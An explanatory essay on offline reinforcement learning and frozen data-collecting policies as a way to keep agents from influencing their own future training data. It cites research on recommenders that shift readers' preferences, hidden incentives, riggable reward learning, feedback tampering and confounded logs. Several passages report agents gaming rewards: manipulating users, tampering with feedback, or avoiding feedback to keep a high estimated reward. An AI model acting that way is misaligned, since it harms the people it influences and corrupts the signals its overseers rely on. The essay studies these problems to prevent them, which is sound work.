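# Offline and fixed-behavior-policy reinforcement learning as a way to stop agents influencing their future training data

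## How can a learning agent influence its own future training data?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The agent usually gathers its own training data. It acts, a computer records the results, and a training algorithm uses the record to adjust the agent, so the agent's current behavior helps determine what it learns from later. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead trains on a fixed record of earlier interactions produced by other programs or people. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the method mainly for practical reasons, since trial and error is expensive with robots and dangerous with patients. It also has a possible use in AI safety, because an agent that cannot add to its training data would seem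 unable to steer that data toward easy reward. Whether this is true depends on how an agent's behavior affects its training data.

### A news recommender

A news website might use a program to pick the top article each time a reader refreshes the page. The reader then either clicks on the article or doesn't. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes this problem in standard reinforcement learning terms. The *state* is the information the program uses to choose an article, such as counts of the reader's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. The *action* is the article it recommends. The *reward* is a measure of engagement, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The state then changes, partly by chance and partly because of the article, and the program chooses again. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an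 action in each state, and training changes the policy.

The state omits much that affects how a reader will respond. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one out of real interest and the other because his friends appear in the photographs. Their states are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about federal politics. The state doesn't include readers' actual opinions, but those opinions affect what they click, and recommendations can change them.

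An *episode* is the stretch of interaction over which reward is summed for one training signal. Let it be one visit to the site, with thirty recommendations. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, and the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less. The discounted sum from step t onward is the return:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. The *value function* gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. A recommender with a high discount factor can therefore favor an article that few people click on if the article tends to lead to states in which they click a lot. With γ at 0, training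 gives the recommender no reason to do this.

### Who gathers the data, and when

Every recommendation adds the state, the article, the reward and the next state to a *log*. The policy that chose the article is the *behavior policy*, which may differ from the policy being trained. Levine and colleagues sort training methods by which policy adds to the log and when. In *online* reinforcement learning, the current policy recommends articles to readers for a while, the algorithm updates it on the results, and the updated policy collects the next batch of data.

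*Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy gathered. In its classic form, each version of the recommender adds its experience to a shared store, and the next version trains on all of it. Data collection continues throughout, unlike in *offline* reinforcement learning, where a behavior policy gathers the log once, before training begins, and the new policy serves no readers until training has finished. In an intermediate arrangement, a frozen behavior policy keeps serving readers while a second policy trains on the incoming entries. The log grows, but the policy in training adds nothing to it.

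Working systems mix offline and online learning. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, describes a news recommender whose reward combines clicks with a measure of how often the reader comes back. It is first trained offline on logs of past clicks. Once it is serving readers, it can learn online by updating its value estimates after every recommendation or at intervals.

### Three routes from behavior to data

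In the most familiar case, an agent's action changes later states in the same episode. For example, the recommender shows a short explainer about an election, and the reader then opens two longer pieces. Ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to use this effect, since chess, driving and robot control all depend on actions whose benefits come later. If actions earn reward but don't change the outside world, the problem is what Murphy calls a contextual bandit, and it calls for simpler methods.

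Even so, influence within an episode can be unwelcome when it works by changing the reader's opinions. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation. Their recommender made thirty recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, to five types of simulated reader. They trained it by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state.

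With left-wing readers, the learned policy used roughly the first quarter of the episode to identify the reader's political views. It spent much of the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It did this because opposing articles in the simulation strengthened readers' existing views, making these readers more likely to click on left-wing articles later. The policy used some version of this strategy for every type of reader except centrists. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this effect into the simulation, so the experiment provides no evidence about real readers. But it does show that ordinary training will produce a policy that exploits such an effect where one exists, because the reward for a click is the same however the click came about.

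An agent can also influence its future training data through changes to the environment that persist after an episode ends. *Cross-episode influence* is any effect of the agent's behavior in one episode on the situations, rewards or data of later ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, states the usual assumption that one episode does not affect the environment dynamics of the next. Resetting a board game makes that true, but a newspaper reader is not reset between visits. A reader who picks up a taste for transfer rumors during Monday's visit still has it on Tuesday.

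There is good evidence that feeds leave lasting traces of this kind. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the algorithmic one ended up following at least one conservative account, against 8.0% of those who were not moved. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on whom people followed; they kept the accounts they already had. Exposure to the algorithm also changed what people would see without it. The chronological feeds of those newly exposed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The experiment shows that the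 "environment" of a feed carries over from one session to the next, but not that X's algorithm was a reinforcement learner or that anything in its training favored the effect.

Agents that operate software can also influence their future training data by changing the devices they train on. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents on cloud-hosted Android phones. Fully restoring a phone takes several minutes, too long to do after every episode, so their system just returns to the home screen. Changed files and clipboard contents can therefore survive into the next episode, and no reset can undo a social media post. Beechey and colleagues mostly welcome this as practice for messy real-world conditions, but they also run periodic hard resets because leftover changes could otherwise accumulate until a finite set of tasks became trivial. An agent's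 reward would then rise because earlier episodes had left the work partly done, even though its policy was no better at the task.

This second kind of influence serves no purpose in standard episodic training. The return counts only rewards within the episode, and the designers meant each episode to measure how well the policy handles the situation it faces. Some carry-over between episodes is harmless or good (a reader may have learned something), but a score that rises because of it no longer measures what the designers intended.

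In the third route, an update changes the policy's choices, and so changes the data it collects, even if the world stays the same. If an update favors sport, tomorrow's log will contain plenty of sport and hardly any science, even if no reader has changed. This effect, too, is normally welcome, and trial and error would be pointless without it, because the agent learns by trying what looks promising and logging the result. Levine and colleagues list its absence among the obvious disadvantages of offline training, because if the log contains no examples of high-reward situations, the algorithm may have no way of discovering them. But the policy also determines which of its mistakes are discovered. A recommender that has stopped showing science articles no longer collects evidence that readers would have liked them, and training cannot reinforce an action that the policy never takes.

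### Shifts and incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a learning system's input distribution caused by the system's own outputs. A crash-prediction model trained in summer faces a distributional shift when it is used on snowy roads, but the shift is not auto-induced because the model didn't cause the change in weather. A recommender can cause its own shift by driving some readers away, which changes who visits, or by changing what a given reader clicks on.

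Suppose the site scores its recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score will rise if the predictions improve, but also if the readers become more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the second method, in the case of news, a form of cheating, because the algorithm has changed the task instead of solving it as intended. They don't regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision alarm that works changes its own data by making collisions rarer, which is its purpose, and in reinforcement learning designers typically encourage agents to move toward better situations. But designers can't tell from the score alone whether it rose by a means they would accept.

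Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say that a system "has an incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behavior. For example, if some readers are easier to predict than others, an incentive to drive off the difficult ones is present. A myopic training algorithm may hide this incentive, because the training signal for today's choice doesn't include its effect on tomorrow's audience. A less myopic algorithm may reveal it, but the learner may still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

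Hiding an incentive is weaker than forbidding the behavior it encourages. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change its readers also has no incentive to leave them as they are, so it can still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues mention offline training as a common way to hide incentives for auto-induced shift, but consider it potentially brittle because someone who doesn't know that an incentive is present may alter the training set-up and reveal it.

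### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

An observer can't easily tell whether an incentive is hidden from a learner or the learner is just not good enough to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore devised a test so simple that any learner to which the incentive is revealed should pursue it. The test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. In this version, the agent plays against its own previous action.

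| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. Yet an agent that always defects stays in the top row and gets −1/2 every round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the next action is. With a discount factor of γ, the net gain from cooperating is γ − 1/2, so cooperation is the better choice only when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0, the setting in the test, the next reward has no weight and the agent should always defect.

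The labels are awkward, since an agent fails the test by cooperating. Cooperation represents giving up reward now to make later conditions easier, as a recommender would if it gave up clicks today to shape its future readers. With γ set to 0, each round is effectively its own episode, so an agent that cooperates is influencing later episodes, an effect its training signal was supposed to ignore.

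The plain learner in the test uses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Its policy is a single adjustable number that determines the probability of defecting, and the agent receives no information about its previous action. After each round, the algorithm makes the action just taken more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the reward's size. This leads to defection because each reward in the table is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on the previous action and is 1/2 after cooperating and −1/2 after defecting. The second depends only on the present action and is 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. The first part is the same whichever action the agent now takes, so its effects on the policy cancel out over many updates, leaving a steady penalty on cooperation.

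The experiments support this. REINFORCE on its own, with starting learning rates from 0.01 to 1, almost always learned to defect, so the incentive to cooperate stayed hidden. The result is clear, but it comes from a one-parameter policy and does not show how a large network would behave if it had learned far-sighted behavior elsewhere in its training. A discount factor of 0 also does not guarantee defection with other algorithms. Q-learning with the same setting sometimes learned to cooperate, and so did REINFORCE learners under population-based training, which periodically replaces the weakest learners in a group with copies of the strongest.

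## What does freezing the data-collecting policy cut?

Freezing the data-collecting policy removes an agent's influence on its future training data, as long as several assumptions hold. Setting the discount factor to 0 leaves that influence in place and relies on a training signal that doesn't reward it.

### Cutting the loop

A policy usually consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. In online training, the recommender's parameters after update k, written θ(k), determine which articles it shows. The articles affect what readers click, the clicks enter the next batch of data, D(k+1), and the training algorithm uses that batch to compute new parameters:

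θ(k) → articles shown → D(k+1) → θ(k+1)

The old parameters also affect the new ones directly, since each update starts from the parameters the last one produced. That effect is harmless here because it doesn't pass through the readers.

The condition for cutting the loop is that the training data have the same distribution whatever values the parameters in training take:

P(D | θ) = P(D) for every θ

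Here P(D | θ) means the distribution the data would have if someone set the learner's parameters to θ, so a correlation between θ and the data doesn't violate the condition. For example, a learner that starts as a copy of the frozen collector will resemble it, but changing the learner would not change the collector's data.

Under this condition, nothing the learner does can improve its later data. Let u(D) be any measure of how favorable the data are to the learner, such as the average reward or how predictable the readers are. The expected advantage of parameters a over parameters b through later data is E[u(D) | a] − E[u(D) | b]. Both terms equal E[u(D)], so the advantage is zero. The argument doesn't depend on the algorithm, the discount factor or the size of the network, so it applies equally to a very capable learner.

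The prisoner's dilemma against one's own past shows the difference. Suppose a frozen policy plays the game and defects with a fixed probability p, regardless of its previous action. A separate learner with a discount factor of 0 estimates the value of each action from the record. The average reward for defecting is p(−1/2) + (1 − p)(1/2), or 1/2 − p. For cooperating it is p(−1) + (1 − p)(0), or −p. Defecting is ahead by 1/2, and the learner has no means of changing p. In the online game, a learner that shifts toward cooperation lowers p and so raises both averages, which is the benefit that the test is designed to detect. Here that benefit doesn't exist. (The calculation does require the frozen policy to choose each action independently of the one before.)

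### What an absent incentive is

Causal influence diagrams give a more general way to check for such a benefit. They show each decision as a square, each quantity the agent is trying to maximize (its *utility*) as a diamond, and every other variable as a circle. A solid arrow means one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the variable at the other end when it decides.

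Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to define an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive with respect to a variable X if its choice would still affect its expected utility when the choice could act only through X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility.

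A designer can break the chain before or after X. Everitt and colleagues give an example of breaking it after X, where X is a user's opinions. A recommender's posts affect those opinions, which affect what the user clicks. Because the recommender is rewarded for clicks, it may have an incentive to change the opinions. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but the change would no longer affect the recommender's reward.

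Freezing the data-collecting policy cuts the link from the agent's parameters to its later training data. Here the decision is the setting of the parameters, X is the later training data, and the utility is the later training score. The data still affect the score, but they are no longer downstream of the decision, so they have the same distribution however the parameters are set. This is the independence condition again.

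This use of the diagrams goes a little beyond the published work. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) model online learning. They expect many of their results to carry over to offline training but leave the details for later. They also point out that a diagram can prove only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means that one thing may depend on another, not that it does. The proof relies on the missing arrows, each of which is an assumption about how the system works that someone has to check.

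### Four ways to gather data

| Arrangement | Source of new training data | Can it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed log | None; collection ended before training | Yes |
| Frozen collector | A policy that training never changes | Yes, if the learner affects nothing the collector encounters |
| Replay buffer | Successive versions of the learner | No |
| Lagging collector | A copy of the learner from a few updates ago | No |

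A closed log meets the condition most simply, because the data exist before the parameters do. A frozen collector can also meet it while still supplying fresh data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this with Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent for part of its training budget, then split it into two identical copies. One copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the other trained on data from the first copy's play. The learning copy played only in evaluation runs, which weren't used for training. Without training on its own play, it rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games.

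Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a version in which the collector kept learning from its own games while a passive partner trained on the same batches. The partner's data satisfied the condition too, because the partner's parameters had no effect on them. The condition therefore requires only that the collector not respond to the learner, and freezing the collector is the simplest way to guarantee this. However, a collector that keeps learning still influences its own future training data, as in ordinary online RL, and anything it learns to do to those data will end up in its partner's training set.

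A replay buffer, the shared store used in classic off-policy learning, can look more independent of the learner than it is, because most of its records come from older versions of the learner. In the Atari experiments, the active agent learned from the latest million steps of play, and each of the 200 training iterations added another million, so the buffer's entire contents changed every iteration. A larger buffer would dilute and prolong the learner's influence on its data, but would not remove it.

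Lagging collectors are now common in the training of language-model agents. These agents write long answers and call outside tools, so some attempts take much longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would be wasteful. Worker machines therefore generate attempts with slightly outdated copies of the policy while the trainer keeps updating it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures the lag as the trainer's current version number minus the version that generated the text. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 6,000 updates at a lag of about four.

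A policy that lags by four updates is in effect frozen for four updates at a time. The learner's latest changes can't affect its training data during that window, but they can afterwards. Over the course of 6,000 updates, this feedback could have occurred about 1,500 times. Developers also have a reason to keep the lag short, because Li and colleagues found that larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates, the largest lag they tried.

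### A shared world

Freezing the data-collecting policy makes the training data independent of the learner only if the learner doesn't act in the environment where the data is collected. Separate copies of an Atari game meet this requirement because play in one doesn't affect the other, but a news site may not. Suppose a site tests its half-trained recommender on a tenth of its readers every week and discards those records, while the frozen policy serves everyone else and supplies all the training data. The two groups of readers still have friends in common, comment on the same articles and read the same publishers. If the recommender being tested gets its readers to share transfer rumors, the other readers will see them too and click differently, so the learner will have affected its training data even though its own records were discarded.

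The field experiment on X described earlier found this kind of effect. The algorithm led people to follow different accounts, which changed what appeared in their chronological feeds, even though those feeds follow a fixed rule, much as a frozen policy does.

Sites that keep the trial records have a more direct problem, which researchers have studied because it spoils A/B tests, the randomized comparisons companies use to choose between algorithms. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains how it happens. If the new algorithm promotes recent posts, its users produce data about recent posts. The old algorithm then trains on those data too, so the new algorithm affects the group that was supposed to show what happens without it. According to *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023), the pooled data have a different distribution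 from the data either algorithm produces on its own.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, looked for the effect in a large commercial recommender. The company had assigned whole countries either to its usual algorithm or to one that boosted recent content. Countries with the usual algorithm engaged more with boosted content during the test if their viewing had overlapped more with that of the boosted countries beforehand. Countries with similar viewing may also be linked in other ways, such as through the same creators, so the comparison doesn't prove that shared training data were the only route for the effect. This hardly matters for a frozen collector, since any of these routes would break its independence.

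Brennan and colleagues compare three ways of separating the two algorithms. Designers can train each algorithm only on its own users' data, assign whole clusters of similar users to the same algorithm, or divide the articles as well as the users, so that neither group sees the other's articles. In simulations each design reduced the bias, but none was free of problems. With less data or fewer articles to choose from, recommendations get worse, possibly by different amounts for the two algorithms. A team that wants to protect a frozen collector faces the same choice. Separate logs keep the learner's records out of the collected data, but keeping out its effects on the world would require separate articles and separate communities.

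### Records that the learner selects

The independence condition can also fail inside the training software. Hu and colleagues filter out outdated records to keep them from destabilizing training. For each token in an attempt, their software compares the probabilities assigned by the generating policy and the current learner, and it discards the attempt if the average difference is above a threshold. Li and colleagues' filter instead ranks finished attempts partly by how long they have waited and partly by how far the policy has drifted since generating them. In both systems, the learner's parameters help determine which records it learns from, and they would do so even if the collector were frozen.

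How much this matters depends partly on whether the filter counts as part of the data or part of the algorithm. If it counts as part of the update rule, the log itself remains independent of the learner. No filter can add an event to a closed log or make a reader easier to please. The drift measure used by Hu and colleagues also ignores reward, so it doesn't directly favor records that make the learner look good.

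But a filter can still make the learner's task easier. Li and colleagues warn that ranking attempts by age alone may reject more attempts at hard problems, which take longer and so are older when they finish. Training then shifts toward short, easy examples. If a developer measures progress on the records that pass the filter, the score can rise even though the policy hasn't improved. Using both a fixed rule for sampling from the log and a fixed test set avoids this problem.

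### Rewards that people revise later

The rewards in a log may be revised after the log is collected. A site might decide that clicks are a poor measure of value and ask readers to rate last year's recommendations. The states and actions in the log stay the same, but the ratings depend on what the readers now think. If a trial version of the trained policy has been making recommendations to them in the meantime, it may have changed their opinions and therefore its own training data.

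*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), calls a process for learning a reward function *uninfluenceable* if the result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions may uncover but cannot change. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whatever career a parent recommends, and banking brings a reward of 10 while medicine brings 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals the answer, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward function by choosing whom to ask, and the paper calls the process *riggable*.

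They also define a weaker property, calling a process *unriggable* if the agent's actions make no difference to the expected reward function. An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns them when the other side wins. White's victory is still rewarded half of the time, so the expected reward function is the same. But the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

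An influenceable process can also reward an agent for avoiding feedback. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. The agent gave the two careers equal weight until it asked, so collecting the banker's money was worth 4.9 to it. After asking, it could earn at most about 1. It learned to collect the money without asking, which earned −0.1 by the correct reward function. Similarly, the news site's policy might sway the people who rate the log, and it might also gain if dissatisfied readers left before anyone asked for their opinion.

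Armstrong and colleagues show that any reward-learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using the reward function it would have produced if a fixed default policy had acted. They compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward written in the envelope an hour ago cannot affect that reward. An agent told to maximize whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write the reward itself. An agent told to maximize the reward the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on can still write in it, but gains nothing by doing so.

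A closed log with finished ratings is like the envelope from an hour ago. Ratings from readers who have encountered only the frozen policy are close to the hypothetical envelope, except that a separate group of people replaces the calculation of what would have happened. The drawback is that frozen ratings keep their mistakes, and designers often want to revise rewards because the original ones were wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A site that reopens its ratings to correct them may give the policy some influence over its own rewards.

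It may be unclear whose ratings should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences an AI system can change. Each definition either may permit undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Readers' earlier opinions are at least independent of the policy, but they aren't necessarily better.

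A less drastic remedy changes only how the agent gets feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and trains only on that score. Suppose the action it carries out corrupts the feedback by adding some amount c to every score. Because the agent drew the other action independently, c is as likely to inflate the score of a good action as of a bad one, and its effect on the policy averages out to zero. In a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper with their feedback, while agents trained this way avoided tampering and still did the task well.

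The guarantee requires the corruption to affect all questions equally, as a button that adds ten points to every score would. It does not cover a policy that gives readers a taste for transfer rumors, because that raises the ratings of some articles and not others. The method is therefore weakest against the kind of influence that matters most for a recommender.

### Three kinds of feedback

Even when every assumption holds, freezing the data-collecting policy removes only one of the ways a policy and its surroundings affect each other. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), distinguishes three kinds of feedback. *Control feedback* is the policy's reaction to what it observes, as when a thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold. The rule stays the same, but the actions change with the temperature. *Behavioral feedback* changes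 the rule itself through trial and error, as when a smart thermostat adjusts how quickly it turns on the furnace based on how well it has kept the temperature steady. *Exogenous feedback* occurs when the wider domain changes in response to the deployed policy. For example, video makers might turn to outrage and conspiracy because a recommender favors videos that grab attention.

Gilbert and colleagues think offline training removes only behavioral feedback. A recommender trained on logged data still reacts to each click once it is serving readers, and publishers still adapt to what it promotes. Gilbert and colleagues expect a policy trained offline to be less prone to exploiting flaws in its reward, but they regard exogenous feedback and drift as a greater concern because the policy can't adjust online when the world changes. They therefore recommend continuing to monitor for mismatches between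 the training data and current conditions.

This classification fits a closed log well, because nothing publishers do after deployment can alter existing records. With a frozen collector, the kinds of feedback are harder to separate. If a trial version of the learner is already running and publishers respond to it, the collector will record their response, and the learner will train on it. Through this exogenous feedback, the learner regains the influence over its training data that freezing the collector was meant to remove.

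### Absent in one run, hidden across several

Krueger and colleagues describe offline training as a way of hiding incentives and warn that it may be brittle. This seems to contradict the argument that a closed log leaves no incentive to hide, but both can be correct, depending on how much of the system's lifetime one considers.

Within a single training run on a closed log, the incentive to influence training data is absent, even by Krueger and colleagues' definitions, because nothing the learner does can alter the data. They say the same of ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict labels from examples drawn from a fixed distribution.

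Most commercial systems, however, go through more than one training run. Suppose the news site trains a recommender on January's log, deploys it in February, and uses February's log to train a successor in March. If the February recommender makes its readers more predictable, the March recommender will score better. The incentive is therefore present across the whole sequence, but it is hidden because the run on January's log gives no credit for anything that happens in March.

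Krueger and colleagues compare hiding an incentive in this way to the use of a test set, the examples developers hold back to measure a finished system. A system could always score better by fitting itself to the test answers. Withholding the answers prevents it from learning to act on that incentive, though the incentive remains. The protection fails if someone uses the test scores to guide training. Likewise, selecting recommenders by their results over many months could reveal the incentive that separate offline runs had hidden. Even without such selection, retraining might cause readers' tastes to drift.

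The warning is therefore too strong for a single run on a closed log, but accurate for a service that retrains regularly. The site's engineers can move from the first case to the second without changing the training code, just by deploying the new recommender and scheduling another run on the data it collects.

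## Can correlations in a log imitate an incentive to shape the future?

A learner can act as if it were investing in its future data even when it has no influence over that data. This can happen if an action in its log tends to coincide with good conditions that the action didn't cause. Freezing the data-collecting policy keeps the learner from creating such correlations, but doesn't remove those that the frozen policy produces.

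### Q-learning without a future

The effect appeared in the prisoner's dilemma test, where an agent plays against its own previous action and should defect if only the current reward counts. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on the test with a discount factor of 0. In three of the five runs they plotted, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

The algorithm averaged the rewards for each action and took the action with the higher average, but chose at random one time in ten. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would favor defection. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. Its current action is therefore correlated with the hidden state, which is determined by its previous action.

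An occasional defection during a cooperative streak earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. If that average overtakes the average for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earns −1/2 each time, and soon returns to cooperating. In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07.

The result depends on how the agent starts. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection, and set the first state to "cooperate". Of the 30 agents, 10 then mostly cooperated. Without a similar start, agents always learned to defect. Cooperation also never became the main behavior under *context swapping*, in which learners rotate through copies of the game and so face the results of each other's moves. Still, the algorithm gave no weight to later rewards, so the cooperation must have come from the correlation.

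### The same error from a frozen policy

A frozen policy can produce this correlation too, as a calculation from the same reward table shows. Suppose the policy repeats its previous action with probability p and otherwise switches, so that both actions are equally common. The log contains each action and its reward but not the action before it. The average logged rewards are:

Defecting: p(−1/2) + (1 − p)(1/2) = 1/2 − p

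Cooperating: p(0) + (1 − p)(−1) = p − 1

| Probability of repeating | Average for defecting | Average for cooperating | Better in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Defecting |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | Neither |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Cooperating |

Cooperation looks better once p exceeds 3/4. A longer log wouldn't help, because these are the true averages for the data.

Cooperation's lead in the log is (2p − 1) − 1/2, compared with γ − 1/2 in the original game. The correlation between successive actions, 2p − 1, replaces the discount factor γ. At p = 0.9, a learner with a discount factor of 0 therefore makes the same choice as a learner with a discount factor of 0.8 would in the original game.

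In this game the mistake happens to increase the learner's reward, since constant cooperation earns more than constant defection. But suppose a coin toss sets the state each round, and the frozen policy sees the result and matches it with probability p. The logged averages are the same as before, so at p = 0.9 the learner again cooperates. Cooperating now brings no later benefit and earns an average of −1/2 per round, while defecting would earn 0. Cooperation by a learner trained on such a log is therefore weak evidence that it has learned to shape its future.

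Either of two changes to the log makes the learner defect again. If the log includes the previous action, the learner can compare the two actions within each state, and defecting does better in both. If the frozen policy instead picks each action by a coin toss, p is 1/2 and the correlation disappears.

### Hidden causes in real logs

The unrecorded previous action is an *unmeasured confounder*. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) defines this as a hidden factor that affects both the logged action and the reward or state that follows. In the paper's driving example, bad weather makes drivers brake and also causes accidents. If the log omits the weather, braking may appear to cause accidents. Similarly, a news site's editors might promote election explainers on busy news days, when readers click on everything. A recommender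 trained on the clicks alone would overrate explainers and show them on quiet days too.

A frozen collector causes this problem whenever it acts on information that the learner lacks. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) demonstrates this with the video game Pong. The learner trained on a fixed expert's play but couldn't see the opponent's side of the screen. The expert tended to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots looked better in the data than they were. Standard deep Q-learning lost almost every point, while a modified version that assumed the worst possible result for any action the expert hadn't taken won almost every point.

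Across twelve games, the modified learner scored 1.04 on a scale where 1 is the expert's level, while the standard learner scored 0.10. Confounding can't explain the whole gap, because a standard learner that played the masked games itself, and so had no confounded data, scored only 0.13 in the same number of steps. The masks also mostly hid things a player didn't need, which favors a cautious policy.

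Medical records contain confounders that matter more. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested a model that learned drug and fluid doses from intensive-care records. Guidelines call for more treatment when lactate, a marker of shock, rises. But doctors also withdraw treatment when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the records don't label those cases. When Ren and Liao raised only the lactate values, the model cut treatment by about 15%, though treatment partly recovered at the extremes. The model had scored higher on standard measures than an alternative that increased treatment as lactate rose. Without labels, Ren and Liao can only infer that comfort care caused the pattern, but cutting treatment as lactate rises is dangerous either way.

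Confounding can also make a policy look better than the people who produced its log. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients. In one evaluation, the learned policy outscored the physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of the rewards that the patients' initial condition predicted, the lead fell to 0.0025, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The records included each stroke's severity, so recording a confounder doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will separate its effect from the treatment's. Rhee regards the subtraction as a stress test, because it may also remove part of a real treatment effect.

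### Copying the wrong cause

Policies that learn by imitation, training on an expert's recorded actions without rewards, face a related problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian ahead. It will match the recordings well, but on the road it will brake only if the light is already on.

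De Haan and colleagues cite a driving-simulator experiment in which a policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). They also added the previous action to the inputs in several simpler tasks. In Pong, this too improved predictions but worsened play.

Recording the previous action corrected the learner in the prisoner's dilemma but can mislead an imitator, because the two learners estimate different things. In the dilemma, the learner estimates rewards, and the previous action is one of their causes. The imitator predicts the expert's next action, and the previous action is a good predictor of it even when it isn't the expert's reason. For example, a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago, but a policy that repeats its last action may never start to brake.

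As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by running the candidate policies. Both methods need information from outside the log, and running the candidates lets the learner's own behavior influence which policy is selected. Some later methods avoid this. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the previous-action problem entirely offline, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where human demonstrators looked to identify the relevant parts of an image.

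### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Sequence models, including language models, can make a similar mistake when they act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

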